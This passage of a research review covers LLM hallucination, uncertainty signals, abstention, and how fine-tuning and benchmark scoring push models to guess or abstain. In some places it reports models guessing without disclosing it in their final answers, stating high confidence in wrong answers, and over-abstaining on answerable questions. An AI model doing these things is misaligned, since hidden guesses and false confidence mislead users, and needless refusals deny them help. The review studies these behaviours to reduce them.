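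The method starts by sampling several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. Finally, the method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and computes:

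SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If token probabilities are unavailable, P(c) can be the share of answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, whether they are right or wrong.

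Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old. The method also depends on grouping answers sensibly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, these were grouped separately, which made the model seem uncertain even though the answers were compatible.

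Longer texts take more work to check, because two versions of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy over the questions for each claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but checking one page of text requires many extra replies.

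### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy cannot flag a wrong answer that a model gives every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not cover consistent errors learned from false training data. According to Althoubi, *Too Consistent to Detect* found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for stable errors. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because stable errors all have an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so have higher entropy.

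*Too Consistent to Detect* also found that as models grew larger, they made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers to the same question, but just as many or more errors that stayed the same. If that pattern continues, checking whether a model's answers disagree will detect a shrinking share of its errors.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, using five sampled answers per question. The AUROC was only 0.58. Wrong answers were slightly less consistent than right ones, with an average entropy of 0.115 compared with 0.060, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Probes of hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 on the same benchmark, which fits the earlier evidence that models can hold some information about popular misconceptions that their answers do not reflect.

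*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) calculates how much agreement among answers guarantees that the most common one is correct. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of the total probability of all wrong answers, none can have a probability above one half, so any answer above that level must be right. If the largest share is one third, the safe level falls to one third. If one wrong answer can account for the whole total, no level of agreement is safe. On questions where the models' most common answer was wrong, the median safe level was about 67 to 75%, depending on the model. Calculating the safe level requires knowing the correct answer, so a user cannot do it for a new question.

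A model can consistently give the same wrong answer when asked a question repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined repeated runs of GPT-4.1 on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. On 28% of the questions, every replication produced a confidently wrong majority answer, and on 50%, at least one did. These figures probably overstate how often the model had a firm false belief, because some of the agreement came from a preference for options in a certain position and some questions had doubtful answer keys.

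Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, found no evidence that small disturbances affect models more on confident errors than on confident right answers. Okutomi took yes-or-no questions that GPT-4.1 mini had answered with at least 80% confidence, ran them through three open models and added small random changes to the input. The open models' hidden states moved about as much on the questions that GPT-4.1 mini had got wrong as on those it had got right. The test is indirect because the open models may have made different mistakes from GPT-4.1 mini.

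Another option is to compare different models. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that stable errors often differ between models, and that adding a second model's hidden states improved detection. This should help more when one model has learned an unusual error than when both have learned the same popular account of Edison and the light bulb.

### Stated confidence

Users can ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. Reasoning models usually generate their reasoning, then an answer, then a confidence figure that depends on both, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The figure is generated text and need not match the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

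A model's stated confidence can be more informative after it answers than before. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the two and found that, on mathematics questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC was 0.50 before answering and 0.79 after. The improvement was modest for factual recall, where writing out an answer probably adds less information than working through a calculation does.

Recent models still state high confidence in many wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories. Among 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and only 15 were below 50. Stated confidence could still help identify wrong answers if right answers had even higher values, and the models differed in this respect. GPT-5.6 Sol placed nearly all its answers between 90 and 100, which leaves little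 room to tell them apart, whereas Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and separated right from wrong better.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence. Even a fairly accurate model can do worse than this baseline if it is overconfident. With four options per question, a model that gets 75% right but always states 100% confidence scores 0.25, while guessing at random and always stating 25% scores 0.19. Two models beat the human tester. Scores generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models did not always improve on older ones.

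Developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's stated confidence, but rescaling adds no information. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is right 80% of the time and whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. If the model always states 90% confidence, changing this to 80% makes it perfectly calibrated and improves its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. Users still can't tell from the new figure that every error involves converting time, a pattern that would let them predict each one.

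Kumaran's experiments suggest that stated confidence partly measures something other than correctness. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, the model received its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Confidence on the ten-point scale predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set (median 0.13). For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness.

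Part of this could arise because a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level. Confidence would then predict abstention very well even if it were a genuine but imperfect estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention but barely predicted correctness. Adding a direction associated with stated confidence to Gemma 4's hidden state also changed its later choices. A stated confidence of 90% therefore seems to be better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is right.

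### Acting on stated confidence when errors are costly

Even an imperfect confidence estimate can help a model to decide when to abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)λ, which is at least zero when:

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain when told that a wrong answer carries a penalty of up to 100 points. A model should answer only if it is at least 50% confident when the penalty is 1 point, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made no real difference.

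On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 nano's decisions about whether to answer often didn't match its stated confidence. Its average stated confidence was about 51%, well below the 91% needed to justify answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10. Yet at penalties of 10 or more, only 19% of its decisions followed the rule of answering only when confidence is high enough. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule for it, using its stated confidence, its average score rose from −0.69 to −0.004, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. The other nine models improved too.

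But even with the rule applied, all ten averages stayed below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. The stated confidence was good enough to avoid many wrong answers, but not to select a set of questions on which answering scored better than abstaining at these penalties. The questions were unusually hard, and several of the models were small or from 2025.

The way researchers offer abstention seems to matter. In Kumaran's two-step design, models without reasoning abstained on 6 to 83% of the questions. Okutomi asked GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no questions, first requiring an answer and then allowing it to abstain when a question was too poorly specified. With the option to abstain, the model answered only 43% of the questions. Confident errors fell from 21.1% of all questions to 2.8%, but correct answers also fell, from 64% to 32%.

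### Passages that do not contain the answer

A model may also lack information because the prompt does not provide it. This often happens in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt, but those passages may not contain the answer.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if the supplied text supports a plausible answer to it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Applying this definition does not require knowing the right answer, so software can check for sufficient context while answering users' questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model of the time, matched human labels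 of whether the context was sufficient on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

Supplying passages made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages answered some of the questions. But when the passages didn't contain enough information, the models still often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, possibly because text on the right topic is enough to prompt an answer.

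Leading models correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions for which the context was insufficient, so abstaining on all of them would be a mistake. Some of these correct answers came from knowledge learned in training, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore predicted which answers were wrong by combining the model's own confidence with a label for whether the context was sufficient. Abstaining on the answers judged most likely to be wrong raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10%, although the label did not help in one combination of model and dataset.

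Whether a passage gives a model enough information to answer a question depends on what the model already knows. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, include this in their definition of sufficient evidence. They gave models the same question with different pieces of evidence, such as a patient's history with or without the imaging results, and measured how often sampled answers were right with each. They then trained a model to predict this success rate before answering. On diagnoses from hospital records, Kimi K2.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.84 for the trained estimate. On questions that required combining several Wikipedia passages, the improvement was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.79. The training needs many questions with known answers, and its estimates apply to the particular model that answered them.

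### Definitions withheld from contracts and invented vocabularies

A gap in the prompt is harder to notice when the text seems complete. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause will probably conclude, wrongly, that the distributor must report use of a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. Nothing in the clause suggests that a definition is missing, whereas the dog owner's question about prednisone visibly lacks the dog's weight.

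A sufficiency check would probably miss the problem too, because the clause supports a plausible answer and so seems to meet Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context.

Wu and Xiao tested this kind of gap with multiple-choice questions. Some came from commercial contracts, and others from vocabularies they invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The invented vocabularies contained common words with new meanings, made-up words, and words with their usual meanings. Each model answered the questions with and without the relevant definition.

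The models from OpenAI could follow a definition when they had one. On 1,244 separate questions that stated a new meaning for a word, GPT-6 Astra followed it 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash managed only 63.0%. With the definitions withheld, error rates on the invented vocabularies were:

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
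| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Made-up words caused fewer errors than redefined ones, even though made-up words are the rarest. A model has no learned meaning for a made-up word, so it has to rely on the context. A redefined word already has a familiar meaning, which fits the sentence but leads the model to the wrong answer.

Wu and Xiao then checked whether asking again would expose the errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong on its first attempt. On 93 of these (41%), all ten further samples repeated the wrong answer. A majority vote of the ten samples left 62% of the original errors uncorrected, including 65% of the errors on redefined words.

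Neither disagreement between samples nor stated confidence was much use for detecting wrong answers. Across 456 of the questions, each had an AUROC of about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. On redefined words, disagreement fell to 0.56 and stated confidence to 0.46, so the model was, if anything, slightly more confident when it was wrong. The model chose from fixed options, so this test is narrower than measuring semantic entropy on free text. But a model that picks the same option ten times would be unlikely to express ten different meanings in its own words.

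Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, reports its own confidence, which better distinguished its correct answers from its errors on contract questions when a definition was available. The AUROC was 0.64 without a definition and 0.87 with an explanation drafted from the source. The errors differed between the two conditions, so this does not prove that the definition improved the model's calibration. The reported confidence was also less useful as a warning when the definition was missing, which is when users need a warning more.

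A second model would not have caught most of these errors either. On the questions both models answered, DeepSeek V4 Flash made 78% of the errors GPT-6 Astra made, compared with an expected 29% if their mistakes were unrelated. Both models may have relied on the same ordinary meanings, but the questions could also be difficult for other reasons.

The source definition fixed nearly all the errors on the invented vocabularies. A definition that the model wrote from its own knowledge hardly helped:

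| Text given to DeepSeek V4 Flash | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 69.9% | – | – |
| Definition from the source | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Definition written by the model | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

Asking a model to explain its terms before answering is therefore a poor substitute for looking them up. The missing information was only in the source, and the model's own explanation tended to restate the terms' usual meanings. An explanation that another model drafted from the source raised accuracy to 94.9%, so the source's exact wording was not essential.

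Real contracts were harder. Supplying the definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0% on 1,500 questions. This corrected 163 of 320 errors but changed 83 correct answers to wrong ones. In one case, the definition referred to an exhibit redacted from the contract. Other errors may come from incomplete definitions, faulty questions or mistakes in applying a definition.

The study's main weakness is its questions. Models drafted most of them along with the answer keys, and two checking models agreed with the key on 18 of 20 questions about the invented vocabularies but only 13 of 20 about contracts, so the results for the invented vocabularies are more reliable. One author reviewed 27 questions and found 14 invalid or unsupported by the source, although the review deliberately included many disputed ones. Removing those 14 barely changed how well the scores ranked errors.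 Neither set shows how often missing definitions mislead ordinary users, or what the models would do if they could search the document or ask a question.

### Medical questions with the right answer removed

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave models an explicit way to abstain. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model stated more than 80% confidence.

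| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 87% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69% | 18.6% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made less than half as many confident errors, because it stated lower confidence. A system that sent every answer with a stated confidence below 80% to a doctor would catch most of GPT-5's errors. Comparing only abstention rates would make GPT-5 look more dangerous than GPT-4o.

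Llama 3 8B abstained on only 15.6% of the questions and stated an average confidence of 97%, but the average probability of its chosen letter was only 28%, close to the 25% of a random guess among four options. GPT-4o's two figures were 86% and 88%, so its token probabilities would have given no better warning than its stated confidence.

These abstention rates are hard to interpret as a measure of how models handle missing clinical information, because the researchers removed the correct answer from the options but left the facts of each case unchanged. A model that had worked out the diagnosis would not find it among the options, but "insufficient information" would also be inaccurate, because the case contained enough information to reach the diagnosis. Some models may therefore have picked the closest remaining option. Adding an option such as "none of the above", or deleting a key symptom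 or test result from the question, would distinguish this behavior from a failure to recognize missing information.

A second experiment has a similar problem. The researchers added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, and stated confidence hardly changed. But the questions themselves were the same and accuracy stayed about the same, so there was no real reason for stated confidence to fall. Four of the five models were overconfident with or without the warnings, while GPT-5 was slightly underconfident. The experiment does suggest that a general warning in the prompt does not effectively reduce overconfidence.

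### Which gaps each signal reveals and when retrieval helps

How well a signal works depends mainly on whether the gap leaves the model with several competing answers or one familiar one:

| Signal | Fact never learned | False version learned | Information missing from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Often low, unless a common answer fills the gap | Usually high | Low if several answers seem possible |
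| Disagreement between answers | Usually the best of these signals | Little or none | Weak if a familiar meaning fits |
| Stated confidence | Some warning, varying by model | Little warning | Weak for hidden definitions |
| Sufficiency check on the supplied text | Finds that passages lack the fact | Can pass a false passage | Finds visible gaps, probably not hidden definitions |

Retrieval is most useful when a document contains a fact that the model never learned. A system can avoid unnecessary searches by searching only when a signal indicates doubt. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had GPT-5.5 judge each option in medical questions as true, false or unknown. If it judged any option "unknown", the system searched SNOMED CT, a standard database of medical terms, and the model then judged all the options again. The share of questions answered correctly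 rose from 82.9% to 92.5%.

A model's answers and stated confidence cannot reveal missing knowledge when the model is wrong but shows no doubt. Without supplied evidence, GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" for only about 2% of the options in one set of questions and under 1% in another. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong judgements with an AUROC of 0.69 on the first set, so a confidence threshold would also have missed many errors. Asking the model for its confidence before it answers would avoid generating an unnecessary answer, but *Beyond Calibration* found this signal too unreliable to use for deciding when to search.

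Because a model can be confident and wrong, it is safer to decide whether to search based on the type of question. A system could always search for current office-holders, medical doses or legal terms, however confident the model is. The sources must be better than the training data, since passages that repeat a false birthday would only confirm it. For contracts, the system also has to retrieve the right part of the document. In Wu and Xiao's experiments, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44% of the time. They recommend storing each definition with its scope and with links to the clauses and exhibits it mentions.

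Models could also learn to depend less on what they remember. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced most names of people, places and organisations in the pretraining text with placeholders, so that the models learned few facts about them. With passages retrieved from Wikipedia, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 44.9% of the questions in one standard set correctly, against 35.7% for an ordinary model of the same size. It also abstained on 19% of the questions, against 11% for the ordinary model. The models were small and received further training on each task, and the method removes nearly all their ability to answer from memory. Still, the result supports the idea that remembered facts can interfere with using the supplied text.

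A search can't find information that only the user has, such as the dog's weight. The answers in these experiments offer little evidence that a model would request such information when it is less obviously missing.

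## How fine-tuning and grading teach a model to guess or to abstain

Even a well-fitted base model makes some errors about facts missing from its training data. Post-training can teach it to say "I don't know" in those cases, but it can also teach it to guess. This can happen when developers fine-tune the model on sample answers that state facts it never learned, or when their scoring makes any guess worth more than "I don't know."

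### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

When developers fine-tune by example, they train the model to reproduce sample answers to sample questions. Suppose one sample answer gives the birthday of a little-known singer, and the pretraining data did not include that date. The model learns the date, but it may also learn to answer similar questions with a date even when it doesn't know the right one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in 2023.

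*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested the effects of fine-tuning on new facts. According to the summary in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models may learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts that fit what they already know. Once they have learned the new facts, they may make more errors about the old ones.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly under every version of the prompt, and as unknown if it answered correctly under none. They fine-tuned the models on 8,000 facts of each kind, then tested them on other known facts left out of training. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these held-out facts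 peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it memorised the unknown facts.

| How the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown facts, all parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and unknown facts, with self-distillation | over 93% | about 91% |
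| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Attention layers, which pass information between tokens, seem to hold few of a model's facts. Self-distillation penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning.

New facts seem to make a model lose old ones by interfering with those it represents in a similar way. Kaplan and colleagues also trained models on invented places. When the names looked real, such as "Bergadena", the models began to make errors about real cities like Milan. When the names were codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", the models lost almost no old facts, even after training on a million new ones. Schulman's argument does not explain this difference well. Both sets of examples train the model to answer every question, so a general habit of answering should have done similar damage in both cases.

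However, these tests use questions that the model could once answer, and Schulman's argument applies most directly to questions it never could. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis of that case, which found that when fine-tuned models didn't know an answer, they imitated the answers their fine-tuning data had given to other questions they didn't know. A model will therefore state a date if those answers state dates, and it should learn to say "I don't know" if they say that, which is the idea behind much abstention training.

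Ordinary instruction data can cause the same forgetting, though less of it. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, its accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from the peak. Self-distillation reduced the drop to 1.7 points. Fine-tuning also may not be a good way to add the new facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

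### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" always scores 0, while the most likely answer has some chance of scoring 1. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues state the general result in their Observation 1, that abstaining is never the best response, whatever probability a model assigns to the grader accepting each answer.

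Kalai and colleagues then checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench (which tests software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair response that contains a hallucination.

These scores influence which models developers build and release. Right-or-wrong scoring is also used directly in training, through reinforcement learning, where a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment that compared the usual reward of 1 or 0 with one that penalised errors. The researchers tested the trained models on new TriviaQA questions, using a score that penalised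 errors and gave 0 for abstaining. Qwen3-14B averaged +0.03 after training with the penalty and −0.13 after training without it. All three models scored higher after training with the penalty, on both question sets.

Some models write in their reasoning that they are guessing. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards and print excerpts from its reasoning in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. In one excerpt, the model reaches no result, mentions "time constraints" and decides to guess 1. A user who sees only the final answer would not know that the model had guessed.

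GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning may be an older example. In his talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala blamed the loss on post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. This is plausible, but GPT-4's training also used human ratings, and the published charts don't show how much each contributed.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that more accurate models were worse at abstaining when asked about events after their training data ended, but better at abstaining on mathematics problems with a missing detail.

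### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is above t. Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right. Under plain scoring it is worth 0.3 points, so the model should give it. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and the expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. (The first version of the paper prints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67% instead of 75%.)

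| Target t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Researchers had penalised errors before, and so have some human examinations, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence target in the instructions. If the penalty is hidden, they argue, the ranking is arbitrary, because a small penalty favours models that guess and a large one favours models that abstain. They would also change the main benchmarks rather than add separate hallucination tests. On OpenAI's website, they write that models will keep learning to guess if the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses.

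Stating the penalty may not be enough to make a model abstain if developers have already trained it to guess. The models that Wang and colleagues tested answered almost every question even when they lost 100 points for an error. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with a prompt that rewarded abstention. They offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so a model should answer only if it is at least 70% confident. They also asked the model for a confidence figure and listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence.

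On PopQA, the prompt reduced the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%. The model still gave 81% of the correct answers it could produce. A simpler prompt, which told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain, kept only 47% of those correct answers and made Llama 3 8B refuse nearly every question. Zong and colleagues found that the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect, which may partly explain why their results differ from Wang and colleagues', although the questions were also much easier. GPT-5 mini's accuracy of about 64% with the prompt was still too low to justify answering at these payoffs.

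### Training on "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, changes the fine-tuning examples. Developers ask the model a set of questions and check its answers. They keep the correct answer as the training target for questions the model got right, replace it with "I don't know" for those it got wrong, and then fine-tune the model on the result.

The labels are imperfect, because a lucky guess makes a question look known and a formatting mistake makes it look unknown. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the doubtful labels. They trained a linear probe to predict from a model's hidden state whether the model would answer correctly, then applied it to new questions and kept the quarter with the most extreme scores in either direction. The training target was the correct answer if the probe predicted the model would get the question right, and "I don't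 know" if it didn't. Among the tenth of questions closest to the probe's decision boundary, its AUROC was below 0.6, so those labels would have been little better than chance.

An and colleagues used a score that is high only if a model both answers the questions it can and abstains on those it can't. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0 out of 100 after R-Tuning and 77.6 after training on the cleaned labels. It scored 73.2 after training on the quarter of questions closest to the boundary. With a simpler filter, which keeps only questions that the model gets right in all ten attempts or in none, it scored 76.2. This filter doesn't use hidden states, yet it achieved almost half of the cleaned labels' gain over R-Tuning.

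The trade-off is easier to see in their test with supplied passages, which contained the answers:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| Labels from a probe of the question, unfiltered | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% |
| Filtered labels, probe of the question | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% |
| Filtered labels, probe of the question and answer | 55.8% | 9.2% | 35.0% |

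R-Tuning reduced right answers by 10.2 points and wrong answers by 17.0 points, so it improves the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.6 times the credit for a right one. Filtering the probe labels made the model more cautious in this test. Compared with the unfiltered labels, the better of the two filtered versions reduced right answers by 11.5 points and wrong answers by only 3.8 points. This improves the score only if the penalty is more than about 3 times the credit, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 75%.

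The mix of training examples also affects how cautious a model is. An and colleagues held the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share with real answers. As that share rose, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. In mathematics, training on bare "I don't know" labels would teach a model to give that reply every time, according to *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026). The researchers therefore added worked reasoning to each label.

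### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can use a three-way reward, typically 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. To maximise this reward, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. TruthRL, a method from 2025, trains models this way, and *TIAR* (2026) reports that it reduced hallucination rates by 19.1%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

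Rewards that distinguish between correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions can also train a model to abstain on everything. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a question, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, and the model makes eight attempts at a hard question, getting six wrong and abstaining twice. The average reward is −0.75, so training makes abstaining more likely and answering less likely. If many questions are like this early in training, the model starts abstaining on other questions too. Once it abstains on all eight attempts at a question, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if it could have learned to solve it. *KARL* (2026) reports this collapse in practice, and *Abstention as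 an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives it mathematically.

Arora and colleagues changed the objective to prevent the collapse. They give a right answer 1 point, abstention c points and a wrong answer 0, so c acts as the confidence target. Instead of maximising the average reward, they maximise:

(1 − c) × ln P(right) + c × ln P(not wrong)

Because of the logarithm, training keeps pushing a model to solve problems even when it rarely succeeds. If a model that almost always abstains raises its chance of a right answer from 0.1% to 0.2%, its average reward rises by less than 0.001, but ln P(right) rises by 0.69.

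They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with five levels of c, each paired with an instruction, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but the model still answered too often for the caution requested. It answered at most 17.8% of the problems correctly, so its average reward at c = 0.8 was at most 0.76, while abstaining on every problem would have earned 0.80.

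Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where it could stop before clearing the board to avoid hitting a mine. Rewarding this fallback raised the share of boards it cleared from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the share on which it hit a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. They suggest that learning to play safely leads the model to positions from which it can more easily finish. With the ordinary three-way reward, the model never cleared a board.

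### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but scores the confidence it states. Arora and colleagues compare their method with one of this kind, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is:

y − (y − q)²

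The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the model states 90% confidence in the answer with a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81) = −0.27. If it states 30%, the expected reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09) = 0.09. In general, the expected reward is highest when q equals the answer's true chance p of being right, which gives p². The reward therefore favors both finding the most likely answer and reporting confidence accurately.

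Software can then hide any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Arora and colleagues tried this and found that their own method gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than this did at every level of caution they compared. RLCR's advantage is that a user can change the threshold after training.

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with training a separate checker. For the checker, they had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each, and trained a small add-on to the model to predict which answers were right. For the model itself, they used four versions of reinforcement learning. They tested each method at targets of 65% and 85% and averaged the results:

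| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the target | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Original model's confidence, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.043 |

The checker answered more questions than the recalibrated model and made fewer errors on them. Its three runs took about 2 hours of training in total, compared with 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs, whose results varied widely. One likely difficulty is that when the model answers on every attempt at a question, a larger penalty lowers the rewards for right and wrong answers equally. Subtracting the average reward then cancels the penalty, so it has no effect until the model sometimes abstains. These runs were short and used a single model,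 so they are weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

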